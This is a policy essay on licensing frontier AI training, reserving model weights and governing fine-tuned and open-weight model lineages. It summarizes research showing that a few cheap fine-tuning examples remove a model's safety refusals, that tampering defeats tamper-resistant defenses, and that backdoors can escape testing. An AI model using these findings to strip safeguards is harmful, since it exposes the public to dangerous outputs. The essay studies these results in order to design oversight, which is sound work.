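1. The company applies for a license. It names its owners, the people responsible for safety and every site where it will train or store frontier models. It shows how it would keep thieves and its own staff from copying the weights, and how it would pay for harm it caused.

2. The authority inspects the company. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline gives the oversight body this power before it grants a license, when an applicant has the strongest reason to cooperate.

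3. Before each run, the license holder files a plan with the expected computation, the sites, the data and any weights the new model will start from. The authority rejects the plan if those weights come from a deployed model that someone changed after release, or from a derivative.

4. During training, the company reports any large departure from the plan and tests the model at agreed points. The authority can stop the run if the model shows a dangerous ability earlier than expected.

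5. After training, the company sets aside a copy for future generations, and outside testers examine the model. The authority then decides separately whether the company may release the model and whether it may train a successor from the reserved copy.

6. For as long as it holds the license, the company reports serious incidents and applies for renewal at fixed intervals. The authority can add conditions, suspend the license or withdraw it.

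The two decisions in step 5 can differ for the same model. A model might be safe to offer as a monitored service but have a fault that later models should not inherit, or it might be too dangerous to release but still useful as a parent for a safer model.

Waiting for a licensing decision costs money. If 50,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for two months costs about $144 million. The developer would probably use the chips for something else, so the real loss would be smaller, but the law should still set a deadline for each decision. If the authority misses it, the training run should stay forbidden, because automatic approval would reward applicants for overwhelming the authority with paperwork. The applicant should get a quick appeal instead.

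The law should let universities, public laboratories and groups of developers apply as well as companies, if one legally responsible body controls the weights and can answer for every site. Government laboratories should follow the same procedure, with a reviewer from outside the agency that runs them. If they were exempt, the state could start frontier model lines that nobody else had checked. The authority should also examine the people in charge of each applicant. The Sanders–Casar bill would bar some violators from working in the industry for ten years, which would stop them from closing one company and applying through another.

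### Arguments against licensing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) expressed doubt that regulators could put licensing into practice, because experts had not agreed on standards or measurements for safe AI and it was unclear which part of government would enforce them. The paper also warned that regulatory goals can conflict. A sequestration rule faces such a conflict over its reserved copy, because letting more outsiders examine the copy improves testing but makes theft easier.

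The lack of agreed standards is a serious problem for a license that certifies a model as safe. It matters less for conditions about security, parent weights and incident reports, which an inspector can check without a complete theory of AI safety. An authority could begin with those conditions and add test results as the tests improve. Until then, the license would control which models are used to start new lines of models better than it would control the quality of those models.

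Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that keeping capable models out of the wrong hands gets harder each year, because better hardware and methods let more people afford to build one. The falling cost of reaching a given capability supports their argument. If the aim is to keep one dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, licensing can only delay its spread. A sequestration rule has a more limited aim. It governs the succession of leading models, and training those models still takes so many chips that few organizations can attempt it.

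Even so, enforcement has to be strong enough to affect those organizations. Obernolte and Trahan's draft caps the penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would take nearly three-quarters of its revenue. At $50 billion a year, the same fine is less than 1 percent of revenue. As a company grows, a fixed fine becomes a fee for breaking the rule. Losing the license and the prison sentence of up to 20 years in the Sanders–Casar bill are harder to treat that way.

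Altman's 2023 testimony made some people suspect that licensing would protect companies like his. Compliance costs can have that effect even if nobody intends it. A cost of $20 million a year is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies also employ the specialists whom the authority would need to hire or consult. Altman later asked for rules that would not slow the industry down, which complicates the suspicion, because a company sure to gain from licensing had reason to keep asking for it. But by then Washington had also lost interest in regulation.

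An authority can limit capture by scaling fees to revenue, publishing its reasons for each refusal, and barring its senior staff from joining a license holder for some years. It should not ask current holders to approve new applicants. Even with these measures, experienced applicants will have an advantage, and newcomers will find their first application the hardest.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to Anderljung and colleagues, the programmer and educator Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing would concentrate power further by giving a few companies and governments full access to powerful models while everyone else got limited versions. He wanted the law to regulate how people use models and leave development open. Narayanan and Kapoor also worried about concentration, partly because a fault in a model that many people depend on can harm all of them at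 once.

Sequestration strengthens Howard's objection. Under an ordinary license, outsiders could improve a published model until it rivaled the leading models. A sequestration rule would forbid that, even if those outsiders were more careful than the license holders. High costs already restrict frontier training to a few organizations, but the law would make that limit permanent for anyone who couldn't obtain a license. To compensate, the law could require license holders to sell access on equal terms and let independent researchers test their models. Regulating use alone would not solve the problem that Anderljung and colleagues raised, because someone who steals the weights will not follow rules about using them.

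Licensing also concentrates power in the government. A secretary who can redefine "advanced" AI and enter any data center could favor political allies or punish critics. The statute should therefore set the criteria for changing that definition, and a court should be able to overturn a license refusal quickly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the Sanders–Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that society would lose the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). His objection applies most strongly to a ban or pause, because licensing allows approved development to continue. Researchers who only study or adapt existing models may never need a license. A university that wants to try an unusual training method at the frontier would still face an obstacle,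 but the authority could offer it a research license with a lower fee, fewer financial requirements and no right to release the model.

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win. Roll Call reports that others, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That supports regulation, but it doesn't show how much harm a delay would do. In the capability data from Ho and colleagues, the ten best models were within about four months of one another, so a two-month review before each training run could change their order.

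Most of that cost would disappear if the authority reviewed the next plan during the current run. A domestic law can require foreign companies to get a license before selling frontier models in the country, as the Sanders–Casar charter would, but it cannot stop them from training abroad. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which would address training abroad more directly.

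### Competition among license holders

Even under a well-run licensing system, license holders still compete with one another, much as selection continues among the cells that make sperm. The company that wins the most customers and investors has the most money to train the next generation of models. If careful testing slows a company down, the model lines that continue may be those whose owners tested least.

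Suppose two license holders each earn 10 units from a new model if they release at the same time. Either can release three months sooner by shortening its safety tests. If only one does so, it takes 4 units of revenue from the other. Shorter testing adds 6 units of expected damage, of which the company bears 1 and the public 5. The table shows one company's result.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
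|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 10 | 6 |
| Company cuts testing | 13 | 9 |

Cutting the tests earns the company 3 units more, whatever the rival does. Both therefore cut them and earn 9 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested fully. The public bears 10 units of expected damage. A license can change these numbers only through its conditions.

Anthropic's safety policy illustrates this pressure. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A leading developer thus made its willingness to stop depend on its rivals' progress, though one company's decision about a voluntary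 promise can't show how every license holder would behave under a legal duty.

Other statements from 2026 fit the same pattern. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries did too. In September, according to WLRN, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed. The companies may partly be seeking credit for restraint they don't expect to have to show. If they mean what they say, a rule binding all of them would give each the assurance it wants.

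In the example, making companies pay for damage deters them from cutting tests once each is liable for more than 4 of the 6 units of damage. If a company is liable for all 6, it earns 10 units by testing fully and 8 by cutting tests when its rival is careful. When its rival is careless, it earns 6 by testing fully and 4 by cutting tests. Penalties also work if the expected loss exceeds the 3 units a company gains by cutting tests. An authority that catches one violation in four would need a penalty above 12 units, which is more than the company earns from the model. Losing its license could cost the company that much because it would also lose the earnings from future models.

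The conditions that a drafter could attach to a license have different weaknesses.

| Condition | Effect on competition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, backed by insurance | The company pays for risks it creates | A catastrophe could cost more than the company and its insurer can pay |
| A minimum testing period | Nobody gains by releasing sooner | A company can spend the whole period on poor tests |
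| Shared safety findings | A fault found by one company helps the others avoid it | Companies may withhold findings that reveal their methods |
| A common pause ordered by the authority | A company that reports a danger does not fall behind its rivals | Foreign developers can continue |

Issuing a single license would remove domestic competition, but it would create the monopoly that Howard feared. If several companies held licenses, the minimum testing period would be the easiest condition to enforce, because an inspector could compare the date training ended with the release date. The authority would need to choose the tests or appoint the testers, because companies would otherwise pick tests they expected to pass.

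The common pause most directly reduces a company's reason to hide bad news. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is aimed at a company whose own actions pose an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer that reports a dangerous ability could lose months while a rival with a similar model carries on. A license could instead let the authority pause every holder whose model might have the same ability until each has tested for it. The first company to report would still lose time, but so would its closest domestic competitors.

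## Judging what fine-tuning can change in a released or hosted model

A training license controls who may start a new line of frontier models. Most people who change a model will only fine-tune it, and a rule that covers them needs separate tests for whether fine-tuning made the model harmful and whether it started a new line. The table uses four invented cases.

| Fine-tuned model | More harmful than its parent? | Founds a new line? |
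|---|---|---|
| A hospital's note-taker that still refuses dangerous requests | No | No |
| A tutoring chatbot that has lost its refusals | Yes | No |
| A well-behaved model near the frontier that clearly outperforms its parent | No | Yes |
| The same model without its refusals | Yes | Yes |

A training license deals with the last column. The tutoring chatbot needs a different remedy, such as a duty to test it before any student uses it.

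### How little training it takes to weaken safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied two models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests: Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has open weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5.

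Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Another ten examples, none of them openly harmful, had much the same effect. Ordinary datasets for making models more helpful also weakened the safeguards, though less.

A compute threshold can't be used to detect this kind of change. If chips cost $2 an hour and sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Any threshold high enough to exempt the hospital also exempts someone who spends twenty cents removing a model's refusals.

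Both of those models are out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings of each. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

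Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Without that limit, one model's general accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent. That model scored as harmful on the main measure but may have been too damaged to help anyone do harm.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, offers one explanation for why so little training is enough. It reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. If so, fine-tuning has to undo only the wrapper. A developer that publishes weights should therefore test what the model can do with its refusals gone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing this rigorously.

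### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave on subjects absent from its new training data. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, because the model does much worse on some test questions than on others.

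Researchers tried changing the pace of training to see whether a model could learn the narrow task and still behave well elsewhere. None of the schedules clearly achieved this. They also found that the original model's internal activity on a test question could help predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on it. If this holds for other models, testers could use the original model to choose which questions to ask its fine-tuned versions.

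A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write patient notes and tests it only on patient notes could miss misbehavior on other subjects. The test has to include subjects far from the training data, even when the customer means well. Misbehavior on many subjects doesn't by itself make the fine-tuned model the start of a new line, because it may be no more capable than the original model.

### What fine-tuning adds and what it only brings out

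Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled outsider could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation but couldn't train a similar model from scratch. The researchers trained one version to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the model at biology, giving it a web browser, and at computer security, using 264 practice hacking puzzles.

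Some biology scores rose sharply after fine-tuning. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat an approximate expert baseline of 20 percent. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. The two performed about equally on outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio.

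Training on computer security barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose only within the margin of error, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and training on a few hundred more puzzles did not fix these problems.

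According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither kind of training brought the model to the "High" risk level in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and the result applies to one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues also note that they did not try restoring the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

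The experiment shows how an authority could measure a gain in capability. Suppose a parent model scores 0 on a biology test as released, 20 once it stops refusing and 25 when it also has a browser. If a fine-tuned version with the same browser scores 31, fine-tuning has added 6 points, because the parent could already score 25. To apply the draft's capability test, the authority should test the parent without refusals and with the same tools, or it will mistake lost safeguards for new capability.

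Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw, because it can make a model reliable at something it previously managed only occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 2 percent, a hundred attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. If training raises *p* to 60 percent, the model may still produce only answers its parent could have produced, but its user no longer needs a hundred attempts. The difference matters most where failures have consequences. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but on a live system the failures would probably expose the attacker.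 An authority should compare parent and derivative on the same number of attempts, and count a large rise in first-attempt success as a gain in capability.

A company that builds on someone else's model may gain more this way than OpenAI did, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to improve. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell what such a company has done. Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently based on DeepSeek's R1, to estimate how much browsing could improve an open model. They couldn't tell whether Perplexity had fine-tuned R1 or only built software around it.

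At the same chip prices, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of a 10²⁵ threshold. The capability test is therefore the part of the draft most likely to apply to a company that spends this much on reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to withstand tampering

Developers of open-weight models want their safeguards to survive fine-tuning by other people. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to achieve this by repeatedly attacking the model during training.

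1. The developer suppresses the knowledge with an existing method, which need not resist tampering.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
3. The developer measures how confidently the attacked model predicts dangerous text, then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would leave it less certain.
4. The same adjustment penalizes any loss of skill on ordinary text.
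5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, in this case 750 times.

Training therefore minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = λ₁ × *L*(after attack) + λ₂ × *L*(ordinary text)

The first error is low when the attack has failed, and the second is low when the model remains useful. A larger λ₁ puts more emphasis on resistance. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. They aimed for uncertainty because an older approach, which tried to make the attacked model as wrong as possible, had failed. The model learned to be extremely wrong for the attacker's first few steps and then recovered.

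The tests ran 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25.

| Version | General knowledge before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Most resistant earlier method | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
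| Tamper-resistant training | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The defense withstood most of the attacks but lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points. It was much weaker at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Hossain and colleagues later retested the method on refusals. A version published by the original team reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only 18 percent on a general test where the undefended model scored 45 percent. When Hossain and colleagues applied the method themselves to three models, it slightly reduced average harmfulness in one and had no effect on the other two. They didn't retest dangerous knowledge, so their findings don't directly contradict the biosecurity results. A regulator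 still should not accept a developer's own figure, because they also cite a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands of steps, while independent testers have broken the best defenses within several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats before training began, because a model can't be made to reveal something it never learned. The filter flags each document that contains at least two suspicious terms from a preset list, and a small classifier then decides whether to remove it. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

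Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text) each, filtering the training text for some of them, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what defenses added after training could withstand. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

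This is still a small attack in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily run it for longer. They think good data would be harder to get, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. The protection therefore depends largely on the scarcity of expert-written material, which a government or a rich criminal group could pay for.

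Filtering has other limits:

- The model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.
- Filtering works on precise facts and seems not to prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text, so it is unlikely to stop emergent misalignment.
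- Reducing the amount of material may not be enough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as one trained without that reduction.

More precise filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes fragments of documents instead of whole documents, and reports that filtering works better as models grow. But it warns that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and it also recommends other safeguards.

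In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model match one trained on everything.

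| Weights in the model | Fragments needed after filtering alone | After filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. It had little effect on general text, though the largest model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even in the largest model, the attacker needed only about a ten-thousandth as much text as the original training used.

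Filtering alone failed after 100,000 fragments in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it still worked up to 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The models also differed in size and subject, so a regulator can't use either result to set a safe number of fragments.

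None of these defenses prevents someone from using the model to start a new line of models. A model without knowledge of viruses can still be developed into one that programs better or is a more capable agent. Tamper resistance can reduce the harm a derivative does in a particular field, but a sequestration rule would still have to restrict what people build from the original model.

### A hosted version from upload to retirement

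Suppose a company wants a chatbot that tutors high-school students in chemistry. It sends a few thousand sample conversations to a provider, which fine-tunes a hosted model on them. In the service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the only setting customers controlled was the number of training passes over their data. The provider kept the weights and gave customers an address where their software could send requests to the model.

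The provider can screen the conversations before training, which should catch openly harmful material. But one of Qi and colleagues' ten-example sets contained no such material, so the provider also has to test the finished version. Honest customers need this test too, because they may assume that the original model's safeguards are still intact. Tests can miss a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so the provider should keep monitoring the version while students use it.

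A provider can also limit how much training a customer buys. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. One defense, tuned for the purpose, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in another. Against the full attack, none of the tuned defenses kept the score below 0.82. Those tests used open models, so they don't show how well any commercial service would resist such attacks, but they suggest that a defense too weak to protect published weights may still be useful to a provider that controls the training.

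If the provider withdraws the base model, the effect on the tutoring version depends on how the provider stored it. An adapter stops working without the base model, but a complete modified copy could keep running, so somebody has to delete it. The customer has no weights to save, but it can still use its sample conversations to fine-tune a newer model. The new version may develop the same faults or different ones, so the provider should test it from the beginning.

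A customer's fine-tuned version of a hosted model is the closest match to a somatic cell that AI offers. It specializes, works on its host's servers and ends with its host, but only if the provider deletes it, whereas an animal's somatic cells die with the animal without anyone deciding that they should. The provider is likely to hold a training license, and it stores every customer's version, including the most successful ones. It could merge those into its next frontier model without any customer knowing. For hosted models, the ban on building from changed weights therefore has to apply mainly to the provider. What the provider may learn from customers' data needs a separate rule.

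A clause for hosted fine-tuning could read:

*A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer must keep the weights under its own control and test the version, on subjects beyond the customer's own, before anyone uses it. It must record which base model the version came from, store it apart from the weights reserved for future training, and delete it within a fixed period after withdrawing the base model.*

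While the tutoring version is running, it can still give a student dangerous instructions. The provider can switch it off within minutes and, if the fault came from the base model, switch off every other version of that model. Hospitals may be using some of those versions, so the law should require notice before an ordinary withdrawal and allow immediate shutdown in an emergency.

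## Judging whether open weights can be kept from founding new lines

A provider can switch off a hosted model for all its customers at once. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had told the company that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. If it had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using them and building new models from them.

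### What grows from a published model

Developers publish most open models on Hugging Face, a website that stores model files and their documentation. It had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 555,755 on March 18, 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million. Few of these can be near the frontier, but some open models now do a large share of commercial work. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes that figure from a congressional report, which warns that the figure leaves out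 companies that run the models on their own machines.

Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees from the labels that developers attach to their models. They downloaded the label data for every public model and looked for a tag naming its parent, the model it was made from. Each tag gave them one link in a tree. They then collected the models' documentation pages, called model cards.

One of the trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children. Five were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were quantizations, which store each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children, but their descendants brought the tree to five generations. Some lines on the site run to nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues found that quantizations and adapters are far less likely than fine-tuned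 models to have children, so a regulator with few staff could watch the fine-tuned ones first.

To measure family resemblance, they turned each model's labels into a list of numbers *v*, with one number per term and more weight on rare terms. The similarity of two models is

(*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (|*v*₁| × |*v*₂|)

which is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. Models from one family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Two siblings that had changed at random would differ by both sets of changes, while each would differ from its parent by only one set. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction.

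The study compared descriptions of models, so it is better evidence of what developers record than of what models inherit. Two sibling models may look alike because the same software filled in their labels. Child models also list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, but a model can keep a language that its new owner no longer mentions.

Derivatives usually have sparser documentation than the models they came from. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Model family trees also include only the relationships that developers declare. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the parent tag blank, so an authority would need to test for ancestry as well as check labels.

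### Models with more than one parent

Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their similarity analysis, because a family with merges is no longer a tree. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. If they become more popular, nearly all the models on the site could end up connected in a single network.

The number of ancestors explains why this would trouble a regulator. A model produced by five successive generations of two-parent merges can have 2⁵ = 32 different ancestors at the top of its tree. Suppose 10 percent of the available models may not be used for frontier training. If developers chose parents at random, the chance that at least one of the 32 was forbidden would be

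1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97 percent

Developers don't choose at random, because merging works best between related models. The 32 places would therefore often hold the same few models, and the real figure could be much lower. Still, a rule that traces only a model's main parent would miss most of its ancestry. The law should treat a merged model as a derivative of every parent, however small that parent's share of the weights.

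The parent models may also have different release terms. If one forbids commercial use and the other allows any use, whoever merges them has to follow both sets of terms, but people who download the merged model will probably see only one license label.

### Why publication is permanent and release terms bind weakly

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on ways to govern open-weight models, accepts that developers cannot recall them after release. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and an authority persuades 99.9 percent of them to delete it. Ten copies remain, and any one of them can be copied to replace those deleted. Hugging Face could remove the model, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes the platform as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. Removal would make the model harder to find, but people could still share it elsewhere.

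Developers can use release terms to try to control what others do with open weights. Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses, such as sexually explicit chatbots. When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model on Hugging Face lists a different license from its parent, the new license is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licenses with no such provisions.

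Laufer and colleagues checked 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licenses in 15 percent of them, or about 48,000 pairs. When the researchers arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the changes, 84 percent of all changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Seven of the first eight licenses were commercial or otherwise restrictive, and none of the last eight was commercial.

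If each generation had a 15 percent chance of a new license, 44 percent of lines (0.85⁵) would still have the original license after five generations. Permissive licenses may allow some of these changes, and developers sometimes fill in the license label carelessly. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of being sued.

That fear is probably small for most people on the site. To enforce its terms, a developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and go to court, perhaps in another country. Someone who gets the model from a third party under an MIT label may never see the original terms. Large companies have more to lose and more lawyers to warn them, so release terms may restrain the few firms that could afford frontier training more than they restrain hobbyists. But the developer can waive its terms or decide not to enforce them.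 A ban on founding new lines therefore belongs in a statute, which applies whether or not anyone has accepted an agreement.

### How far the comparison with transmissible cancer goes

Like a transmissible cancer, published weights can outlive their source, spread without entering the germline, and keep changing as they spread. In a line of models 40 generations long, users have many chances to select for something the original developer tried to prevent, much as these cancers have evolved ways around their hosts' defenses.

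The comparison fails in other respects. A cancer harms its host, whereas people download models because they are useful. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images. A cancer cell also divides on its own, while a model file is copied or changed only by a person or by software that a person has set up. The law can therefore influence which versions spread by giving people reasons to prefer them, for example by making tested versions easy to identify. Trying to eradicate derivatives, as a veterinarian would try to eradicate a contagious tumor, would destroy a lot of ordinary software.

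Published weights pose a problem for a sequestration rule that a dog's tumor does not. The tumor's cells don't become eggs or sperm, but a license holder can quickly decide to train its next frontier model from the most popular derivative of published weights. The draft rule forbids this, and this ban is easier to enforce than a limit on copying because it applies to a handful of companies that the authority already inspects.

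### How far open models trail the frontier

Whether an outsider can found a competitive line depends partly on how good the published models are. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months on tests of hacking skill. Later figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

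| What was compared | When | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

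AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because of its setup.

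Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag would equal a gap of about 4.7 points, but Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close. The two figures can differ because the lag is measured back to the closed model that the open one has caught up with, while the gap is measured to the best closed model available now.

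A new closed model can widen the gap in scores between open and closed models without changing the gap in time. Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6, came out on April 20, 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro stood at 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi's distance from OpenAI's best model grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points, but the date of the older model it had matched stayed the same. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a different index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier while remaining 9 points behind the leader. A difference of a few points between two models may also mean little, since Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

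A four-month lag delays when open models gain an ability but doesn't stop them from gaining it. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them with an open one. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. In 2025, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

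The lag could get longer. AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability from two closed models in April 2026 and doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Still, these lags are all under a year. If "near the frontier" means within a year's progress of the best model, the leading open models already qualify, and the license requirement could apply to someone who makes one of them clearly more capable.

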